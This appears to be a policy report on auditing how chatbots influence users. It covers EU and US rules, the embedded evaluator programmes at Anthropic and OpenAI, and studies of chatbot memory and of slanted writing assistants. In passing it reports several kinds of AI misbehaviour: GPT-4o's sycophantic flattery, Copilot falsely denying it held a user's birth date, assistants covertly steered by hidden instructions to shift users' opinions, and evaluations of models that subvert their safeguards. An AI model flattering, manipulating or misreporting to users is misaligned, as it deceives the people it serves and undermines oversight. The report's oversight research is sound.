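Staff have the best access. Google DeepMind's researchers ran the experiments on Gemini, and Anthropic's took part in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. But staff may hesitate to report findings that the company dislikes, because their jobs depend on it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them think they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside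 evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks at the largest AI developers, but it defines those risks as involving mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage, so a chatbot that slowly shifts its users' opinions would not qualify.

Journalists and independent researchers can publish what they like but have little power to obtain evidence. Birhane, Steed and colleagues warn in *AI auditing* (2024) that outside auditors are also vulnerable to retaliation. In 2021, for example, Facebook, citing users' privacy, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using volunteers' browsers to collect political advertisements.

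### What the Digital Services Act opens up

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which makes it subject to these duties. It is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, and OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users for its search function alone. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

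It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT these duties cover, because much of its use involves no web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that a company must also assess risks from "related systems" and argues that the chat function could be one. If the Commission disagrees, the rules might not cover a resident's request for a draft letter about her street, though they would cover her request to look up accident figures. *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (Mondaq) notes that other assistants with live web search could also be designated. The Commission can also scrutinise a chatbot built into a platform that is already designated, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation of X that covers its chatbot, Grok. A companion app or writing assistant with fewer users has none of these extra duties.

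Article 34 requires the company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and serious consequences for mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* A chatbot that favoured one political party would clearly raise such a risk, but one that left users with false memories of their own lives would be harder to classify as a systemic risk unless it seriously harmed their well-being.

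Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal obligations, so she might conclude that OpenAI assessed election risks thoroughly without measuring how much ChatGPT influences voters. The company must publish her report but may first remove confidential information.

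Article 40 gives regulators and researchers separate rights:

- The Commission or the national regulator can demand data, and can make the company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* sets out.
- Vetted researchers can obtain non-public data if their project helps to understand systemic risks in the EU or to judge the company's measures against them. National regulators do the vetting, and the European Commission (2025) lists a commitment to publish the results free of charge among the conditions.
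- Other qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, can request data that is already publicly accessible on the service.

The last of these rights is much more useful for studying a social network than a chatbot, because chatbot conversations are mostly private. A researcher who wants to know what ChatGPT tells people about an election will usually need vetted access. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using such access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. But *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, from December 2025, found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder this kind of research.

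Even a successful request gives a researcher only data, not control of the product. She could ask for the results of experiments OpenAI has already run, but Article 40 does not entitle her to make OpenAI run a new one. She can recruit volunteers for her own experiment without a regulator's permission, and use the company's data to check whether the chatbot treats ordinary users the same way.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

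The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

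The words "aim or effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that anyone intended to distort the person's behaviour. A company could still argue that a tactic its model learned in training was not "purposefully" manipulative. The harm condition excludes many more cases. Even if an experiment showed that a slanted writing assistant changes the letters residents send, a regulator would struggle to call one letter about a street significant harm. The ban also concerns behaviour, so a changed belief or a false memory does not count until the person acts on it.

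Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. It applies from August 2026. It does not require providers to disclose a system's slant, so a chatbot that argues for one side of every question can still comply.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not suspend the ban on manipulation.

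The Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, and the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through an interface or by examining source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

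Developers can show that they meet these rules by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories with the most advanced models must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Signatories should have independent evaluators test for each risk, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none.

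This provision covers changed beliefs more explicitly than any other EU provision described here, but its emphasis on strategic distortion fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that agrees with a lonely user until he believes he is being persecuted. The rules also apply to the model, so an evaluator who tested the model alone could miss influence that comes from how a product is configured.

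### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires a company to let outsiders measure a chatbot's influence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The FTC can also act against a company whose chatbot misleads users.

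Washington State goes further for some users with HB 2225, which its governor signed on 24 March 2026. According to the law firm Jones Walker's *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (2026), the law targets "manipulative engagement techniques", including mimicking romantic relationships with minors, and lets people sue over violations. A lawsuit can also serve as an inspection, since a court can order the company to hand over internal tests and messages. The law covers influence on decisions such as a teenager's decision to keep talking, but it does not protect an adult whose political views a chatbot has changed.

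California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion is artificial if they could reasonably mistake it for a person, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. This law also lets users sue. Apart from these protections, it doesn't address how a companion affects its users' beliefs.

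At the federal level, the only commitment is an accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary. The companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on safety practices. A company could keep all these pledges without measuring how its chatbot changes people's opinions, because a model can fully follow its operator's intentions while manipulating users on the operator's behalf.

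### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

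On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Newer partners have less favourable terms. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks but needs approval to publish.

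METR can question Anthropic's researchers and study its internal systems, but it has no access to customer data, so it cannot read users' conversations to check whether Claude has distorted their beliefs. A clean room like the one described earlier could give METR access while protecting users' privacy, but someone would have to build it for this purpose.

In an earlier METR project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the project was separate from the embedded programme and argued that the details could help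 others to speed up too. That defence is reasonable for research methods. It would be much weaker for evidence about manipulation, since a table of how far users' opinions moved gives competitors little help in building a better model.

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors. Most of their work concerns whether models might act against their developers. Apollo, for example, has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own safeguards (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

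Transluce, a non-profit research lab, comes closest to the subject of influence. Its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests, including some for deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail:

- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.
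- OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

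Transluce itself says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot could reveal whether OpenAI's tests detect manipulative behaviour, which would be useful evidence about how readily a model tries to manipulate people. Measuring how well those attempts work would require human participants, and the published plan includes none.

Critics make a similar complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more people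 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes, rightly on the published terms, that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. It still gives outsiders more access than they had in August, but nothing prevents either company from ending its programme.

### Whether audits lead to change

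The case for this access depends on companies fixing what auditors find. Birhane and colleagues tested whether they do by collecting 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with examples from journalists, civil society, governments, law firms and consultancies. They looked for consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a new regulation, and found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors sought. The academic sample comes mainly from computing conferences, so it omits some influential work in general journals, and it predates most research on chatbots.

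In one of the best-documented successful audits, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests about a year later, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points at all three companies. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Without earlier results for those two, the comparison cannot prove that publicity caused the improvement, but it is what one would expect if it did.

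That audit named its targets, used a measure that anyone could understand and repeat, and let customers compare rival products. An audit of influence could do the same by reporting how much each of several chatbots changes people's opinions on the same questions. But a company may want its product to be persuasive, and an advertiser might well choose the chatbot with the largest effect, whereas no customer of face-analysis software wanted wrong answers.

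A legal duty to audit may produce few public audits. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Many of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell, because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission avoids this problem by publishing a list of the services that must be audited.

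Pressure from users can also work faster than an audit. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, after users posted examples of its flattery. Users can force such a change only when they notice the problem, so audits are most valuable for influence that users don't notice.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "internal" if she has a contract with the company she audits, even if she works for a separate firm. The DSA's independent auditors are internal by this definition, because the European Commission's (2023) audit rules, in the text that Eurlexa reproduces, define an auditing organisation as one that the provider has contracted. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year. The DSA limits this problem by forbidding fees that depend on the result and by excluding firms that sold the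 company related services in the previous 12 months, but it still lets the company choose its auditor.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect what they report. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some plants for a different system, in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a sample of their measurements repeated. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was well above it. Those under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

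The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, the fund or the repeat measurements accounted for most of the effect. Pollution is also easier to measure than influence. But a regulator could copy the design by collecting fees from AI companies, assigning auditors from an approved list and having a second team repeat some of the tests, which would cost little for black-box tests. The main practical obstacle is that few organisations have the expertise, so a random draw among them might often pick one that already works for a competitor. No one appears to have tried this arrangement with AI auditors.

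A group of evaluators proposed a simpler remedy in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture, Anthropic's first named partner, would have trouble meeting that condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Non-profits would use their own funds, so they would take no fee from the company, but this limits how much they can do. They would also still depend on the company for access, which it can withdraw as easily as it can end a contract.

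Public oversight of the auditors could help with both problems. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. SB 813, another California bill from that year, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. A register helps the public identify bad auditors, but companies can still choose the most lenient of the others.

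### A standard for cognitive integrity

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and existing laws supply only parts of one. The Centre for Future Generations proposes "cognitive integrity", which it describes as the capacity to think, decide and act with autonomy. Its example is Sophie, a fictional 14-year-old whose feed keeps showing her posts about self-harm because she lingers on them, and whose AI companion agrees with whatever she says. Separate laws cover misuse of her data, harmful posts and manipulative techniques, but no authority is responsible for the combined effect on her.

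CFG would keep existing laws and have regulators interpret them all in light of this standard. It would also require developers to evaluate their systems' effects on thinking and behaviour, with independent access to data. Where nobody can prove that a design feature harmed a particular person, groups of users could claim compensation using evidence about the whole population. This last proposal fits the evidence that experiments can provide, because a trial can show that a feature shifted average opinion by 3 points without identifying whose opinions it changed.

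Critics can object that the standard is too vague to enforce. Teachers, advertisers and friends all affect how people think, and a company can't tell from the word "autonomy" how much agreement makes a chatbot too agreeable. A government could also use a vague rule to punish persuasion it dislikes. Supporters can reply that the law already works with broad terms. EU consumer law, for instance, bans unfair practices that materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, and courts have gradually worked out what this means.

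The reply is persuasive for interpreting existing laws, where cognitive integrity would only help a regulator choose between readings. It is much less persuasive for compensation, because a company should be able to find out in advance what it will have to pay for. A regulator would therefore have to specify an outcome, a comparison and a limit. For example, it could limit how much more certain users become of an untested belief after three months with a chatbot that remembers them than after three months with one that doesn't. Researchers could measure that difference, but they could not say how much of a difference should be allowed, and CFG's recommendations do not set a figure.

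## Can users see what an assistant has stored and inferred about them?

Several chatbots have a settings page where a user can see, without a regulator's permission, what they have stored about her. Suppose the resident opens this page a month after writing to the council and finds the entry "User wants the street closed to through traffic". The entry may not be accurate, since she had no firm opinion until the assistant began suggesting sentences. Even if it is accurate, she can't tell from it whether the chatbot's latest answer about local buses would have been different without it. Researchers have studied what users can see, and whether it is accurate, much more than whether users can tell how a record changed an answer.

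### Saved entries, past conversations and passing inferences

Saved entries are short notes, such as "User is vegetarian", that the software passes to the model in later conversations. An assistant can also draw on past conversations by searching or summarising them. Finally, a model can infer something during a conversation, such as the user's age from her phrasing, without the software saving it.

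ChatGPT has moved from the first method towards the second. Saved memories arrived in April 2024. A year later OpenAI added a background process it calls "dreaming", which draws on many past chats at once. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version, along with a "memory summary" that users can read and correct. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that by September this summary had replaced the list of individual entries as the default view, though users could switch back.

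| What ChatGPT can use | Can the user read it? | Can she correct it? | Can she delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | Yes, as a list, in the older setting | Yes | Yes |
| Information drawn from past conversations | Partly, as a summary | Yes, through the summary | Yes, if she also deletes the sources |
| Inferences during a conversation | No | Only by telling the chatbot | There is no separate record to delete |

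A user who wants ChatGPT to stop using a diagnosis has to remove it from the saved memories, the memory summary, every current or archived chat that mentions it, any uploaded files and any connected apps. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat may not delete an entry created from it, and that it may keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. AI Toolbox, a software vendor that checked OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, reports that OpenAI says the summary may not include every detail the memory system can use.

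Other companies offer similar controls, but these don't always match their documentation. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou found settings for deleting stored memory in Claude and Microsoft's Copilot (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026). Google's documentation for Gemini described an option to delete all memories, but the accounts they used didn't have it, so they deleted the accounts' activity history instead.

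### Entries that users did not ask for

OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that the user has "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Users' own records contradict this. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such records in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their histories using the right of access in the EU's data-protection law and gave them to the researchers, a method called data donation.

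The exported files contained a log message for each update to the saved memories. The researchers matched each log message to the text of the entry and to what the user had written just before. They found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 of the 80 people. To identify requests to save something, they searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". Only 84 entries (4%) followed a detected request, and ChatGPT created the other 96% without one being detected.

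The search may have missed some requests. A user who wrote "keep this in mind" might not have counted as asking, and the trigger words listed in the paper are all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Zaman and Hoque's September 2026 study used a broader search on 7,051 memory updates from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who had also donated their records. The trigger phrases included Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and the software accepted near matches to catch misspelt requests. The study found no request for 95.4% of updates.

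The close agreement between such different groups of users suggests that language and spelling explain little of the result. Both searches looked only at the message just before each update, so both would miss a standing instruction from earlier in the conversation. Many users may be happy with entries they didn't request, since an assistant that waits for instructions is less convenient. But a user who believes the help page has no reason to look for entries she didn't request. ChatGPT sometimes displays a notice when it saves something, but the notice didn't always appear in Zaman and Hoque's informal tests.

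Dash and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o, classify every entry using the legal definitions of personal data. It classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data, and 7% as containing data in specially protected categories, such as health or religion. These figures are approximate, because when two of the researchers checked 100 entries, they agreed with the model only 74% of the time on average. Over half of the people had at least one entry in a specially protected category, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks.

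The model also found psychological information in 52% of entries, and here the researchers agreed with it 93% of the time. The label covers a lot of ordinary material. Nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, a category that includes any preference or goal, such as wanting a new job. Others were more intimate, including one that said the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

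Health information is harder to count. Zaman and Hoque report that 2,899 of their 7,051 entries, or 41%, disclosed something about health. But the same paper gives 5,760 entries its lowest risk score, which is for text with no personal health data. That leaves 1,291 entries, or 18%. Zaman and Hoque also argue that condensing conversations into entries amplifies the risk to privacy. Their scores don't show an increase, since about 3.6% of both entries and conversations fell into the two highest risk levels. An entry might still be more dangerous than a conversation with the same score, because it is easier to find and stays in use.

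### Faithful to the conversation, but not always true

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a stored entry also appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier entries. They report this as 84% of entries being directly grounded in what the user had said, but the measure doesn't establish that. A long history contains most common words, so some overlap is inevitable. The overlap with only the message that triggered the entry was 47%. An entry can also reuse a person's words and still get her wrong, for instance by leaving out "not".

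In a better test in the same paper, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with about 94%. Some apparently unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. The average user in the study had about 32 entries, so if the ratings are right, roughly three of them were weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that he liked Nirvana.

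That is good evidence that most entries reflect the conversation. But an entry can reflect the conversation and still be false about the user, because people ask questions for friends, write fiction and try out opinions. The resident's entry about the street would pass GPT-4o's test, since her letter did support closure. A true entry can also later become false. Zaman and Hoque describe a passing question about a symptom turning into an entry about a "persistent" cough. Testing for truth would require asking users to mark the mistakes in their own entries, which neither study did.

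OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to go out of date. Its newer system revises them in the background, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. OpenAI says the system also recalls relevant facts better in the company's own tests. However, a record that changes by itself is harder to supervise, because a user who corrected her summary in June cannot assume it is the same in September. The donated records date from before this change, so their accuracy figures don't apply to the summary. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's exported files no longer seem to include memory entries, which may make the studies difficult to repeat.

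### Comparing the memory page with what a chatbot reveals

Data donation shows how a product treats real people, but only through records that the company chooses to export. Jarin and colleagues looked for information that users can't see by creating synthetic personas, so that they knew every detail about each one. They tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika.

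They created two personas covering 83 attributes, from diet and job to blood type and credit score. They chose unusual but plausible details, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult, so that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess them by luck. Software then posed as the personas and asked each product for help with everyday tasks such as emails and household budgets. In these conversations, it mentioned the attributes naturally and never asked the chatbot to remember anything. The whole audit, which also tested other kinds of conversation, took about 3,800 sessions.

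The researchers next deleted the chat histories but left the rest of the stored memory in place. They copied the memory page, if the product had one, and asked "What do you remember about me?" Then they asked about each attribute by name. The table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed.

| Product | Memory page | General question | Targeted questions | Targeted questions minus memory page |
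|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 31.3 points |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 30.1 points |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 34.9 points |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 0 points |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 9.6 points |

The paper's summary says that visible memory reveals around 20% less than the products store. That figure is an average of gaps in percentage points, which comes to 21.2 for the memory page, so it does not mean that users see about 80% of the record. Together, the five memory pages showed 86 attributes, while targeted questions revealed 174, so the pages showed only about half as many.

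Claude's page was incomplete despite its gap of zero. The page and Claude's answers to targeted questions each revealed 21 attributes, but all the methods together revealed 26. Claude also stored less than the other products, which may matter more to some users than a complete list.

OpenAI suggests that users who want more detail than the summary gives "just chat with the model". The audit suggests that this works only if the user asks specific questions. ChatGPT's answer to the general question covered fewer attributes than its memory page did, and few people would think to ask about their blood type. Even a specific question can produce a false denial. Copilot, for example, said it had no record of the persona's date of birth, then gave the date when asked less directly.

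The results are good evidence that an assistant can keep more about a user than its memory page shows. They don't establish where the missing details were stored. The products might have kept a hidden list, or they might not have finished removing the chats that the researchers had just deleted. The exact percentages are also uncertain because the audit used only two personas. The ChatGPT results may not describe the summary that users see now, because OpenAI was introducing its new memory system during the weeks of the audit, first to paying customers and then to free users.

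### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues then deleted everything they could, waited 48 hours and asked the targeted questions again. This time they measured the share of answers that gave the correct detail. These percentages are lower than those in the table because they count every answer, whereas in the table one correct answer was enough to count an attribute as stored.

ChatGPT gave the correct detail in 35.0% of answers after the researchers deleted only the chat history, and in 26.7% after they also deleted its saved memories. Copilot's rate fell only slightly, from 24.8% to 23.8%. Gemini's fell from 10.3% to zero and Claude's from 10.1% to 0.6%, while Replika still answered 13.4% correctly. Even Gemini revealed a few details when asked less directly, so none of the five products passed completely.

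Some of the remaining answers could be guesses, because not every attribute is as distinctive as a rare illness. The researchers could have measured this by asking the same questions from a new account with no information about the persona, but they describe no such comparison. Guessing is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT still identified a persona's ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, but a delay in deletion might. OpenAI says that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, and two days may not have been long enough. Repeating the questions after a month would help to distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion.

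For now, the surest way to protect a personal detail is not to disclose it. Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, that rewrites a question so that it says less about the person asking, such as by turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 questions, the researchers judged that nearly all the rewritten versions revealed less and that about nine in ten still produced a useful answer. They didn't test whether ChatGPT then saved fewer details. The tool also has a drawback for people who want advice that takes their circumstances into account.

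Zaman and Hoque recommend a notice whenever a chatbot saves something sensitive, as do Jarin and colleagues. Zaman and Hoque's version shows the saved detail and has buttons to undo or edit the entry. Neither team tested such a notice. It would let users see entries they hadn't requested, but not inferences that the chatbot never saves.

### A dashboard for the model's guesses

Inferences of this kind exist only in the model's internal activity, so reading them requires white-box access. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a chatbot that displays some of them. A panel next to the conversation shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence level for each. The user can change any estimate and have the chatbot answer again.

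The dashboard relies on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The researchers used an openly available model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, and had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users whose characteristics were known. After each user's last message, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the model's activations at that point as a list of 5,120 numbers, *x*. For each category, such as "older adult", the probe learned a list of weights, *θ*, and calculated:

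probability = σ(*θ* · *x*)

Here *θ* · *x* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ converts that sum into a number between 0 and 1. On invented conversations not used to train the probes, the best accuracy was 98% for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

The system's estimates were less accurate for real people. In a study with 19 participants, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns. That figure overstates the system's ability, because all the participants had at least a college degree and at least 17 of them were between 18 and 34. A panel that always displayed "adult" and "college", and chose the gender at random, would have scored about 80% or better. Over whole conversations, the estimates were also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). The researchers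 didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check that estimate.

Participants still liked the dashboard. They rated their desire to see the model's estimates 6.1 out of 7 on average, though five found it uncomfortable to be assessed. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its estimates. That could mislead them, because a chatbot that guesses a user's age correctly may still give bad advice.

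Usually only the company behind a commercial chatbot could build such a panel, and it would have to decide which guesses to display. A panel of four characteristics would not have shown the resident that the model had classed her as a supporter of the closure.

### Whether users can tell how an answer changed

ChatGPT's "Memory sources" feature addresses this question more directly. It lists the information the chatbot used to personalise an answer and lets the user edit or delete it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. If the resident asked whether the closure was working and saw her old letter among the sources, she would have reason to be suspicious. But she couldn't learn from the list what the answer would have been without the letter, or which arguments the chatbot might then have included. An auditor would also need to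 check that the list was complete, perhaps by planting unusual details in a persona's history and looking for answers that used a detail the list omitted.

Asking the chatbot for an explanation doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues cite research in which language models gave convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer.

Their dashboard offers better evidence, because it lets the user change an estimate and see how the answer changes. The software does this by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations while the model writes its answer, pushing them towards, say, "low socioeconomic status". The researchers tested this on 30 questions for each characteristic, producing two answers to each question with opposite settings, such as "adolescent" and "older adult". GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on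 the characteristic.

Some of the changes would be hard to notice from a single answer. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it said there were no direct flights. After making the same change, one participant who asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day one. Three participants noticed that they got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Nearly half of the participants found some kind of biased response.

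These tests show that an estimate can affect an answer, but not how much it does in ordinary use, because the software changes the activations more than a casual remark might. The 19 participants also chose what to compare and judged the differences themselves. Most had scientific or technical backgrounds, so they may be better at this than most users.

The study also shows that a record can be wrong about the user and still help them understand an answer. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses when he asked what to wear to a party. The panel showed that the model had classed him as female, which explained the suggestions. A memory page can also be complete and correct without explaining a particular answer. To test directly whether users can explain answers, researchers could show them an answer with its listed sources, ask them to predict how it would differ without stored memory,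 and compare their predictions with the chatbot's answer when memory is off. None of the studies described here did this.

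## Do people notice the influence when they are warned or shown a label?

The simplest remedy for hidden influence is to tell people about it. A developer could warn the resident that its writing assistant favours closing the street, or a law could require a label on everything a chatbot writes. Researchers have tested several such warnings and labels, and in most of the experiments, people who received one behaved much like people who didn't.

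### Writing with a slanted assistant

The resident's example follows the design of a study by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its language model argue in one group that social media is good, and in another that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word, request new ones or ignore them.

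People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Laziness can't explain all of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the assistant also affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

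Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% disagreed that the assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" when the suggestions supported their opinion, and 30% disagreed when the suggestions opposed it. The question is a flawed measure of noticing, because a person can find a one-sided suggestion reasonable. Participants were also poor judges of their own susceptibility. Only about 20% of those whose opinion the suggestions opposed thought the assistant had influenced their argument, compared with 34% of those whose opinion the suggestions supported.

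At the end, Jakesch and colleagues asked people what their opinion had been before they started writing. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, but the opinions they recalled differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used. Some participants probably misremembered their earlier opinion, as the resident did.

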